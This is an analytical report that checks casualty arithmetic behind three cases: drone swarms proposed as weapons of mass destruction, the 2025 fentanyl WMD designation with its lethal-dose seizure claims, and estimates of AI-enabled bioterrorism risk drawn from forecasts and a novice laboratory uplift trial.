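In 2017 the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people down. Russell said that such weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

In 2020, Kallenborn, a consultant who specializes in unmanned systems, defined a drone swarm as a group of unmanned vehicles that share information and adjust their behavior without human direction. This excludes drones that people steer individually, however many there are. He concluded that only armed swarms that move and choose targets by themselves should count as WMD.

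Because he found the existing definitions unusable, he asked why people treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons differently from others. He found three reasons:

- **They do a great deal of harm.** Swarms qualify, he argued, because an attacker can pass any threshold for mass casualties by adding more drones.
- **They can't spare civilians.** Wind may blow a chemical cloud into a town, and software may not be able to tell a farmer with a rake from a soldier with a rifle. One drone's mistake can also spread to the rest of the swarm.
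- **They harm people in unusual ways,** such as disease or radiation. Swarms fail this test, because they carry ordinary weapons.

He counted armed autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they passed two of the three tests. *In Defense of 'WMD'* (July 2020) proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a swarm would need 1,000 drones to qualify, each carrying as much explosive as one hand grenade. He admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary and called for modeling to improve it.

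### Does adding more units make a weapon one of mass destruction?

Kallenborn's rule of thumb counts drones and explosive, and neither is a number of deaths. Getting from one to the other takes at least two more figures:

deaths = drones launched × share that arrive × deaths per arriving drone

Kallenborn estimated neither the share of drones that would reach their targets nor the number of people each would kill. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the drones arrive and each of those kills one person. A swarm of 1,000 would then kill 250 people, close to the 262 deaths Iran reported among 27,000 people gassed by Iraq up to March 1987. Killing 70,000 people, the low estimate for Hiroshima, would take 280,000 drones. Kallenborn grouped swarms with chemical weapons, some biological weapons and possibly small nuclear ones, but did not claim that they match large nuclear weapons.

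Comparing drone swarms to chemical weapons shows how the category of weapons of mass destruction can grow. Chemical weapons are already in the category with nuclear weapons, so drone swarms can be added because they resemble chemical weapons, although nobody has shown that they resemble nuclear weapons. Another weapon could then be added because it resembles drone swarms.

Enough artillery shells or rifles will pass any casualty threshold, but nobody calls them WMD. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and small arms murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. The Muellers had made a similar point about chemical weapons, that a category loose enough to include them might as well include bullets and machetes. The formula "can pass any threshold if there are enough of them" describes almost every weapon, so it can't distinguish WMD from other weapons.

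Russell's remark points to a better reason to worry about swarms. A massacre with rifles takes many people willing to shoot, and artillery needs crews, but an autonomous swarm could grow without more operators. Kallenborn came close to saying this when he argued that a truly massive swarm would have to be autonomous because having an operator for every drone would be infeasible. A nuclear bomb also lets a few people kill a great many. A definition based on how many people have to cooperate in a killing would include both weapons and exclude rifles, without setting a number of deaths.

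Kallenborn's second test, whether a weapon can spare civilians, excludes rifles and guided artillery but not antipersonnel landmines, which can't tell a soldier from a child and which armies have laid in enormous numbers. He cited anti-tank mines as a limited use of autonomy that is unlikely to harm civilians by accident, because of the context in which armies use them. He might say the same of antipersonnel mines, or answer that mines stay put while drones can wander into a city, which is why he considered self-movement important. But a minefield beside a village can harm civilians without moving.

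The second test also depends on software. Kallenborn said that his conclusion held only until machines could reliably distinguish combatants from civilians, and that a swarm with a human choosing its targets was morally no different from other long-range weapons. A software update could therefore move the same drones into or out of the category. In a shorter article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, he conceded that this would make a ban very hard to verify, because full autonomy exists mainly in code.

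Defenses also matter, as Kallenborn acknowledged. Panofsky noted that British defenses in the Second World War shot down only about one in ten attacking German aircraft, but this was enough to cut a German unit to about a third of its strength after ten raids, and London survived. A defense against nuclear weapons would fail if even one large warhead got through, whereas stopping three-quarters of a drone or bomber attack prevents roughly three-quarters of the deaths.

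### Kallenborn's defense of the term

Kallenborn agreed with the critics that "weapons of mass destruction" is vague and open to political abuse, but thought the alternatives were worse. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons" is a precise list, but it doesn't show why those four belong together, so it's no help in deciding whether to add a fifth. It also puts a criminal's acid attack in the same category as a government's chemical arsenal.

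He is right that a list provides no principle for adding new weapons to it. His other main argument, that controls on these weapons are among the most successful in the history of arms control, is weaker because the agreements behind that success (the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention) each deal with one type of weapon by name. Negotiators could write a treaty on autonomous drones without first deciding whether drones are WMD.

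He answered the charge that the label misleads the public by citing a 2012 *Washington Post* poll about the war in Syria. Only 17 percent of respondents wanted the United States to intervene militarily. Support rose to 63 percent if Syria used chemical weapons on its people, and to 70 percent if it lost control of them. The poll asked about chemical weapons specifically, so he concluded that people feared them even when they weren't called "WMD".

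The poll did not compare the two wordings, so it can't show that. By 2012, Americans had also heard officials call chemical weapons WMD for more than 20 years. Kallenborn himself warned that a neutral substitute term could pick up the associations of the old one, and the words "chemical weapons" could have picked up the associations of "WMD" in the same way.

He was more persuasive about the effects of a numerical limit. He wrote that if a treaty banned swarms of more than 1,000 drones, an adversary might build one with 999, but the treaty would still reduce the danger of a swarm of 10,000. He thought it was probably impossible to set an exact threshold for deciding whether to intervene in a war.

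### Drones in Ukraine and the question of deterrence

When Kallenborn wrote, he found no confirmed use of a true swarm against people. The closest case was an attack by 13 crude drones on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Russia reported no injuries, and the group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed an expensive missile launcher.

The war in Ukraine has since produced far more evidence about drones. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology*, an essay written after about four years of fighting there, attributes 80 percent of the war's casualties to drone strikes, even though 75 percent of manufactured drones never reach their targets. It argues that increasing autonomy will weaken today's defenses and that governments may create a new class of WMD in the process.

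The 80 percent figure shows that drones have become the main weapon of a major war, but not that they are weapons of mass destruction, because it is a share of casualties, including the wounded, from an enormous number of separate strikes. By most estimates, artillery caused more than half of the casualties on the Western Front in the First World War, yet the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction doesn't include artillery. The essay also says that human pilots fly most of these drones, so by Kallenborn's definition those drones are neither autonomous nor a swarm.

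The figure for drones that never arrive is more useful because it gives a rough estimate of one term in the formula. It comes from a battlefield where both armies have spent years improving their defenses, so more drones would probably get through to an unprepared city. Kallenborn suggested that if such weapons became common, countries might hang nets everywhere, and Ukraine now covers some of its roads with miles of netting.

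The essay and Kallenborn disagree most sharply about deterrence. Kallenborn found that swarms could be effective mass-casualty weapons but would probably make a poor strategic deterrent, because the target has many possible defenses and nuclear weapons are more reliable. The essay argues that swarms could deter better than other non-nuclear weapons because chemical weapons do too little damage to threaten a whole city and biological weapons could spread back to the country that used them, while a swarm's damage could stay within one city.

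Writing about biological weapons, Enemark argued that a deterrent has to be demonstrable, and that a weapon whose effect depends on the weather isn't credible. A country can show off a swarm at an air show, but it can't easily show what the swarm would do to a defended city. Enemies would have to guess how many drones would get through, and a government confident in its defenses might not be deterred. Kallenborn seems to have the better argument about countries that can afford strong defenses. The essay's argument is stronger for poorer countries, and for a government that only wants an enemy to worry about its cities.

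The essay also presents the spread of such weapons as hard to control. Drones use ordinary commercial parts, and any country that builds them can say they are for civilian or conventional military use. According to the essay, the United Nations has condemned autonomous weapons in principle but has not yet agreed on what "autonomous" means.

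## Fentanyl and the counting of lethal doses

In December 2025 the US government labeled fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction, a label that has so far only been proposed for drone swarms. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, about 100 times as potent as morphine, that American doctors have used for severe pain since 1968. Traffickers also make and sell it illegally, and synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, now account for more than half of American overdose deaths.

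On December 15, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). In it, he called illicit fentanyl "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". His first reason was that 2 milligrams, the weight of 10 to 15 grains of table salt, is a lethal dose. He added that overdoses had killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, that sales pay for cartel violence, and that an organized enemy could use the drug in a terrorist attack. The designation covers illicit fentanyl and the main chemicals used to make it, but not the medical supply.

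The order gives federal agencies five main tasks:

- The attorney general is to pursue trafficking cases, with heavier sentences where appropriate.
- The secretaries of state and the treasury are to act against the assets of people and banks involved in the trade.
- The secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) and the attorney general are to decide whether the military should lend resources to the Justice Department.
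- The secretary of war is to add fentanyl to the military's directives on chemical incidents at home.
- The secretary of homeland security is to use intelligence on weapons of mass destruction to find smuggling networks.

Trump's designation of fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction creates no new crimes, according to a White House fact sheet that Military.com cited in *DEA Signals Broader Crackdown After Trump Calls Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025). It also provides no money of its own.

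### From milligrams to billions of deaths

At 2 milligrams per lethal dose, a kilogram of fentanyl contains 500,000 lethal doses. American officials of both parties have used this kind of arithmetic for years to describe drug seizures. FactCheck.org's *Bondi Far Overstates the Impact of Fentanyl Seizures on American Lives* (2025) includes several examples, and Poynter (2025), a journalism institute, reported the one from the Department of Homeland Security. The last column gives assumptions that reproduce each figure.

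| Source | Amount seized | Claim | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General Sessions, April 2018 | 64 kg | enough to kill 21 million | pure, 3 mg per dose |
| Attorney General Garland, late 2021 | 1.8 million pills | enough to kill 700,000 | 4 pills in 10 are lethal |
| Homeland Security, April 28, 2025 | 64,000 pounds | enough to kill 14 billion | pure, 2 mg per dose |
| Attorney General Bondi, April 30, 2025 | 3,400 kg | saved 258 million lives | 15.18% pure, 2 mg per dose |

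The Justice Department confirmed in an email to FactCheck.org how it calculated Bondi's figure. It multiplied 3,400 kilograms by the drug's purity and divided the result by 2 milligrams, which gives 258,060,000. Homeland Security had published its figure of 14 billion deaths two days before Bondi spoke, and evidently treated the drug as pure. Using the Justice Department's purity would reduce that figure to about 2.2 billion.

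### The same calculation in reverse

Jacobson (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, puts deaths from synthetic opioids at about 42,000 in the year to April 2025. At 2 milligrams per death, 84 grams of fentanyl would have been enough to cause all of them. Bondi's 3,400 kilograms contained about 516 kilograms of pure fentanyl, roughly 6,000 times the 84 grams.

Users consume far more than 84 grams. About 0.2 percent of Americans, or 680,000 people, reported using illegally made fentanyl in 2023. If each took only 2 milligrams a day, they consumed about 500 kilograms over the year, which officials would count as 250 million lethal doses. Synthetic opioids killed about 72,800 people that year, or roughly one for every 3,400 of those doses.

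The daily amount is a guess and is probably too low. The number of users also looks too low, because it would mean that more than a tenth of them died in one year. Correcting either figure would raise the number of doses per death.

Fentanyl's potency does not predict how many people it will kill. Two milligrams can kill a person who isn't used to opioids, but regular users develop tolerance, and a small group of them consumes most of the supply. *STAT debunks AG Bondi's drug bust claims*, a summary of reporting by the health news site STAT, adds that people nearby can often reverse an overdose with naloxone. Dividing by 2 milligrams also assumes that each dose reaches a different person, but most Americans never take an illegal drug that might contain fentanyl. The same reasoning would count a million deaths for a factory that makes a million bullets. The claim that a gram of anthrax could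 kill a third of Americans had the same flaw.

Potency still affects how many users die. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations in Urine* (Tanz, Whitley and colleagues, 2026), a CDC study, found that traffickers in the western United States appear to be switching from counterfeit pills to powder, which is usually stronger. Among western patients in addiction treatment, fentanyl concentrations in urine rose 3.7-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2026, while concentrations fell in the other three regions. Overdose deaths began rising in several western states in late 2024. This is consistent with stronger drugs killing more people, though the study did not test whether the switch caused the rise in deaths. A single national purity figure, like the 15.18 percent in the Justice Department's formula, can hide large differences between regions.

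### Counting the lives that seizures save

Sessions and Garland said how many people a seizure could have killed, but Bondi counted every potential death as a life saved. Her figure for a 100-day period was three-quarters of the US population. At the rate Jacobson gives, synthetic opioids killed about 11,500 people in that time. If Bondi was right, about 22,000 times as many would have died without the seizures.

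She had given a different figure the day before, when she wrote that seizing 22 million pills had saved 119 million lives. That works out to more than five lethal doses per pill, compared with 0.4 in Garland's 2021 figure. Her total probably also included powder.

A better estimate would start from recorded deaths. Suppose that agents had seized a tenth of the supply and that deaths are proportional to the amount people consume. Without the seizures, there would have been about 12,800 deaths in those 100 days instead of 11,500, a difference of about 1,300 lives. Even this estimate is probably too high, since traffickers can replace much of what they lose. Nobody knows the real share seized, because no comprehensive federal data show how much fentanyl is in the country. As PolitiFact's *Trump-era fentanyl seizures have not saved up to 258 million lives* points out, seizures measure only the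 drugs that did not get through.

The same number can therefore be used for opposite purposes. Homeland Security used its figure of 14 billion lethal doses to criticize the Biden administration, though border officers had made the seizures under Biden. Poynter noted that by Bondi's logic, Biden had saved 14 billion lives, nearly twice the world's population.

Trump made a similar claim in October 2025, when he said that each boat destroyed in military strikes on vessels his administration says carry drugs saves 25,000 American lives, according to PolitiFact. At that rate, destroying two boats would save more people than synthetic opioids kill in a year, and the two dozen or so strikes by mid-December would have saved about 600,000. The strikes had killed at least 99 people by then, according to Human Rights Watch's *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'*. Many of them took place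 near Venezuela, but most fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico.

### A yearly toll set against a single attack

The best case for the order rests on the number of deaths and doesn't depend on the 2-milligram figure. Between 2021 and 2023, synthetic opioids killed almost 250,000 Americans, more than half the total the Muellers counted for all nuclear, chemical, biological and ballistic missile attacks in history. Matching 42,000 deaths a year would take a gas attack as deadly as the one on Halabja about every six weeks. Terrance Cole, who runs the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), made the point in the agency's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction*, calling fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case".

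Trump weakened this argument by exaggerating the number of deaths. At the signing, he said that "two to three hundred thousand people die every year" (Michigan Public, *Trump designates street fentanyl as WMD, escalating militarization of drug war*, 2025), which is five to seven times the recorded number.

At the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per expected death prevented, preventing 42,000 deaths would be worth about $600 billion a year. This is a very good reason to spend money on fentanyl, but it doesn't show that the tools for stopping a chemical attack are the right ones to buy. Overdoses are more like the road crashes than the flood in the invented city at the start of this report. About 115 people die each day, in different places, from drugs they bought separately, and a military team trained to reach one contaminated building can do little for them.

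Coroners record fentanyl deaths every day, which gives officials a count that planners for rare attacks lack. Officials can try a measure and see whether deaths fall, and they do not need to infer the danger from the drug's potency.

Supporters also argue that fentanyl could kill many people at once. Andrea Stricker, a nonproliferation analyst, says in a brief for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2025), that skilled governments or terrorists could turn such drugs into weapons. The precedent is the October 2002 siege of a Moscow theater, where about 40 Chechen terrorists took more than 800 hostages. Russian security forces released a gas containing two chemical relatives of fentanyl before storming the building, and about 130 hostages died, roughly one in six.

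The siege shows that compounds of this type can kill a crowd. But a government's security service released the gas in a closed building, and the gas was not the form of the drug that traffickers sell. In *Fentanyl as a Chemical Weapon*, a National Defense University paper, Caves (2019) adds that the Russians wanted to knock people out, not kill them. He thinks some hostages might have lived if officials had told doctors what the gas contained, because an antidote exists. The death toll therefore depended on the medical response as well as the dose.

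### Objections to the label

Caves wrote during the first Trump administration, when Homeland Security officials were considering the same designation. He accepted that an enemy could use fentanyl to kill many people, and that it seemed to meet some official definitions of a WMD. But he questioned what a designation would add, since the Chemical Weapons Convention already treats any toxic chemical as a weapon when someone uses it as one. Chlorine, for example, is not on the treaty's lists, but it counted as a chemical weapon when Syria attacked people with it. Caves saw a risk but no specific threat, and found no evident need for a designation or net benefit from it, at least for the Department of Defense. He was less sure about other agencies. He also worried about the effect on the legitimate medical trade, a concern the 2025 order addresses by covering only illicit fentanyl.

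Other officials had doubts at the time. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* reports that the DEA and other key agencies said they already had adequate tools. A member of the Pentagon's counter-WMD community told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that designating fentanyl a WMD was "like declaring ecstasy as a WMD".

Critics also object that the WMD label doesn't fit the law. In *When Is a Drug a Weapon?*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Del Terzo and Dunne (2025) found at least four definitions of a WMD in federal statutes. The one prosecutors use covers a chemical weapon only if someone designed or intended it to cause death or serious injury. Dealers may be reckless, but they want their customers to live. An executive order can't change the statute, so prosecutors who used that statute to charge a dealer would still have to prove that intent.

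The test in two of the other statutes is whether a weapon is capable of killing a significant number of people. A prosecutor could argue that a kilogram of fentanyl meets this test because it contains 500,000 lethal doses. The argument is weak unless the trafficker had a way to deliver those doses to people who had not chosen to take them. Del Terzo and Dunne observe that handguns kill tens of thousands of people a year, one shooting at a time, but do not count as WMD.

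The WMD statute carries penalties up to death. Brookings notes that many dealers are users who share drugs with friends, and that fear of such charges might stop them from calling for help during an overdose. It also warns that extending the WMD label to other strong drugs could weaken controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

### What has followed in 2026

The order's most contentious provision, on the domestic use of troops, cites a law that lets the military help the Justice Department in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. Mark Cancian, a defense analyst, told Jacobson that the law forbids soldiers to make arrests or take part in searches, but The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, reports that the government can waive those limits. Mirasola (2026) argued in *The Fentanyl Executive Order and Domestic Military Deployments* that using the designation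 to authorize deployments would rest on "absurd legal theories".

Lawmakers have introduced several measures on the subject:

- The *Fentanyl is a WMD Act*, from January 2025, would write the label into the law that governs Homeland Security. It had not received a vote by May 2026.
- *H. Res. 959*, a House resolution supporting Trump's order, was still in committee in June, according to the bill tracker Policy Soup.
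- The *Countering Beijing's Weaponization of Fentanyl Act* (2026), introduced in February, would amend a 1991 law on chemical and biological weapons to allow new sanctions on foreign countries.

Any of these bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. The fentanyl bill that advanced in early December treats the drug as a medical problem. Gliha (2026), in *Bipartisan fentanyl bill passes another hurdle, closer to President Trump's desk*, reports that it would lead to federal guidance for hospitals on testing patients for fentanyl.

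The government has not always treated fentanyl as a weapon. It is hard to imagine any agency defending an operation that let sarin into the country, but in June 2026 the DEA defended an earlier operation that had let in hundreds of thousands of fentanyl pills, according to *What Trump's DEA Says About Biden-Era Fentanyl Fast and Furious* (Lucas, 2026).

In November the columnist David Richardson, who had urged Washington to treat fentanyl as a national security threat, asked to see the results in *We Told Washington to Treat Illicit Fentanyl As a National Security Threat* (2026). It is too early to see them in the death counts. Overdose deaths from all drugs fell from an estimated 81,313 in 2024 to 69,973 in 2025, according to the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), but the order was in force for only the last two weeks of 2025. Deaths from synthetic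 opioids fell faster, from about 48,900 to 38,084, according to Newser's *Overdose Deaths Dropped 14% Last Year*. *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (Jennings, 2026) puts the total for the year to March 2026 at nearly 68,000. The CDC lists naloxone, wider treatment and changes in the drug supply as possible causes of the decline but hasn't worked out how much each contributed.

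## From AI biology tests to expected deaths per year

Biology tests for AI make it easy to repeat a mistake officials made with fentanyl, when they converted milligrams of the drug into millions of deaths and skipped the steps in between. OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems. That score measures what the model knows. Converting it into a number of deaths also requires estimating how many people would use the knowledge to cause harm, how many of them would succeed, and how many people each success would kill.

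Most of that chain depends on uplift, the added ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system. A model can contain a great deal of knowledge but provide very little uplift, because its user could have found the same answers online or can't apply them in a laboratory.

### Six numbers multiplied together

The most detailed public attempt to get from AI biology tests to expected deaths per year is Righetti's (2025) *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Righetti considered only attacks in which one person or a group of up to five, acting without a state or terrorist organization, releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He left out anthrax, arguing that only a better-funded group could mount an attack like the one the Office of Technology Assessment modeled. Because of these exclusions,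 he suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

His model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × share who could succeed in a laboratory × share who would get past the other obstacles × share who would try that year × chance that the virus spreads × deaths if it does

He estimated these first for the present and then for a future in which AI passes two tests. In the first, a controlled trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus by 10 percentage points. In the second, a panel of security experts rates AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Both estimates assume that nobody adds new safeguards. The table gives his central values, with an arrow where the future value differs. The last row is the product of the others.

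| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

(Righetti labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his definition and his totals fit only the opposite reading.)

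The last row adds up to about 8 attacks per 1,000 years now and 57 in the future scenario. Righetti put the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic at 20 percent, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 percent to 1.1 percent. His published figures are 0.15 and 1.05 percent. Biology PhDs account for three-quarters of the risk now, but science graduates account for 60 percent of it in the future scenario because there are so many of them.

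The trial that defines the first test would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in laboratory success from 1 to 11 percent among science graduates. That change alone lifts the yearly chance to about 0.5 percent. Raising the laboratory success of the other two groups brings it to 0.7 percent, and the rest comes from Righetti's assumption that people would be twice as willing to try if they knew that AI improved their odds. About two-thirds of the increase therefore depends on his judgment about the other changes that would accompany the trial result. The second test does not change the estimate, because Righetti assumed that better planning would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the new people reaching that stage.

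### Where the inputs come from

Righetti considers the evidence good for the number of people and for the deaths in an epidemic, but poor for laboratory success, willingness and spread. Where data were lacking, he relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for numerical estimates.

He estimated willingness by averaging the results of two methods. One counts past incidents and probably overestimates the risk. The other estimates the number of Americans who hold beliefs that might justify an epidemic, partly by comparing the sizes of online forums, and multiplies it by the rate at which other extremists turn to violence. The resulting figure for science graduates is 0.03 per million per year, which he says could be ten times too high or too low.

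He estimated how long attackers would keep trying by combining records of terrorist plots with a survey, and checked the estimate against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership. He concluded that roughly half of those still trying give up with each doubling of the time required. If so, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit after a few months, because few novices last longer.

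The 20 percent chance of spread is the hardest input to check because Righetti withheld much of his reasoning in case it helped an attacker, though he offered to share more with some decision-makers. In the accompanying survey, experts' and forecasters' answers to a related question fell into two groups, one high and one low. The median of such answers can be far from almost everyone's estimate, and Righetti gave the survey little weight on this point.

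### Why the published total is 14,000

Righetti gave each factor a range instead of a single value. A computer drew 100,000 random sets of values from those ranges and multiplied the values in each set, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The ranges in the next table are 90 percent credible intervals, meaning the estimators think each has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

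| | Present | AI passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Righetti** | | |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| **Reviewers' medians** | | |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

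Righetti's central estimate for the deaths in one epidemic is 2.5 million. Multiplying that by 1.05 percent gives 26,250 deaths a year, nearly twice his estimate of 14,000. The two figures differ because 1.05 percent and 14,000 are medians, the middle results of the simulation, while 2.5 million is a mean.

The two can differ greatly when a few outcomes are enormous. In an example for his reviewers, Righetti imagined an epidemic with a 50 percent chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40 percent chance of killing 100,000 and a 10 percent chance of killing 10 million. Half the time it kills 10,000, but the mean is about 1 million (he printed 1.4 million, apparently by mistake). Nearly all of that mean comes from the least likely outcome.

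His range for a real epidemic, 100,000 to 10 million deaths, is lopsided in the same way. If it follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its median is 1 million. The table shows the result for each kind of average. The mean probability is estimated from Righetti's interval, again assuming a lognormal distribution.

| Chance of an epidemic | Deaths in an epidemic | Product |
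|---|---|---|
| Median, 1.05% | Median, 1 million | 10,500 |
| Median, 1.05% | Mean, 2.5 million | 26,250 |
| Mean, about 2.6% | Mean, 2.5 million | about 65,000 |

The simulated median of 14,000 is close to the value in the first row, as expected, but doesn't match it exactly because not all of the inputs are lognormal. The middle row mixes two kinds of average, so it is neither a median nor a mean.

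Only the last row gives expected deaths, because an expected value is a mean. The same calculation for the present gives about 8,600 a year. AI would then add roughly 57,000 expected deaths a year, not the 12,000 that Righetti reports.

The median still has an advantage, because the mean depends mostly on the largest epidemics, which are also the hardest to estimate. Righetti found that most published sources implied an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 million to 1.1 million if he excluded epidemics that kill more than 100 million. The median is much less sensitive to these extreme cases, but it represents a typical estimate of the risk and shouldn't be used as the long-run toll.

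### The reviewers and the $100 billion

The reviewers' lower figures are only partly independent. They read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before making their own estimates, which may have moved their figures closer to his. Even so, some of their ranges for individual factors did not overlap.

The experts' median answers to separate questions also may not fit together. Their median chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent a year, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If AI tripled the number of epidemics without changing their severity, deaths would triple too. Each expert may still have been consistent, because the medians can come from different people. One reviewer complained that the method would compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

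Righetti valued the 12,000 additional deaths at $8.75 million each, following US government guidance, which gives about $100 billion a year. His appendix includes values as low as $1.3 million, which would give about $16 billion. At $8.75 million each, the mean increase of 57,000 deaths would come to about $500 billion. The conversion should use the mean because it applies to expected deaths.

Righetti compared the result with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, under which an event must either kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The 12,000 deaths meet the first criterion directly. The $100 billion is a weaker match for the second because it represents what people would pay to avoid the deaths. His estimate of economic losses, about $570,000 per death, comes to only $7 billion. He argued that the risk would justify specific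 safeguards, but that decision-makers should weigh it against other health priorities.

### Asking experts for the probability directly

Forecasters can also skip the six factors and estimate the probability of a catastrophe directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a July 2025 study, co-written by Righetti, that did this. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions.

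These figures include accidents as well as attacks and give only a minimum for expected deaths. If every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected toll would be 300 a year at an annual probability of 0.3 percent and 1,500 at 1.5 percent. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million, the tolls would be 7,500 and 37,500. If it killed 20 million, about as many as COVID-19, they would be 60,000 and 300,000. The forecast is compatible with all of these because it gives the probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, but not the probability of any higher toll.

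The study's most encouraging finding is that, by the experts' estimates, safeguards would remove almost nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but at 0.4 percent if two safeguards were also in place. First, the leading AI models would have to stay closed to download and have protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules. Second, governments would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The safeguards would do less if equally capable models were freely available.

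The experts assigned more risk to a high test score (1.5 percent) than to half of non-experts being able to make a virus (1.25 percent), which is odd because the second condition is much closer to actual harm. They may have taken the test score as a sign of many other abilities, or the difference may be noise. Either way, a gap of a quarter of a percentage point between two such forecasts is too small to support any conclusion.

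### The condition was met, but the forecast did not follow

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, found that o3 had done so by April 2025. A second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met too. Taken literally, the forecasts then implied a risk of about 1.5 percent.

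A later survey did not confirm this. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025. The median estimate of the risk for 2028 was still 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread.

The second survey had a different panel and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage, so an event in its forecast could kill fewer than 100,000 people. Some respondents may have expected safeguards to work. The simplest explanation, though, is that people are bad at predicting how they will react to news. Respondents to the first survey said a test result would make them five times as worried, but when the result arrived, a similar group was no more worried than before.

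### A trial in a real laboratory

Parry and colleagues surveyed people about the result of an experiment that comes close to Righetti's first test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors.

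The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The forecasters had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 and 30 percent, and the superforecasters were closest, at 16 and 8 percent.

Too few people finished for the trial to settle much. Its planners had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so they pooled the results from all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most tasks and finished one task about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube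 more helpful than any single AI model.

Righetti's threshold was a gain of 10 percentage points. The trial by Hong and colleagues found a loss of 1.4 points, with a 95 percent range of roughly minus 10 to plus 7, so a gain of 10 points looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025, at least on these tasks. The trial that Righetti's threshold refers to would be harder, since participants would have to buy their own supplies and complete the whole process, while Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks.

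But Righetti's model multiplies its inputs, so a small gain in percentage points can still matter if the starting rate is low. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing the three core tasks 1.3 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.35. If AI multiplied every group's laboratory success by 1.3 and changed nothing else, Righetti's yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 0.20 percent. With a multiplier of 2.35, it would reach 0.35 percent. This is a rough use of the trial, which tested novices rather than PhDs, but it suggests a much smaller effect than the sevenfold rise in his scenario.

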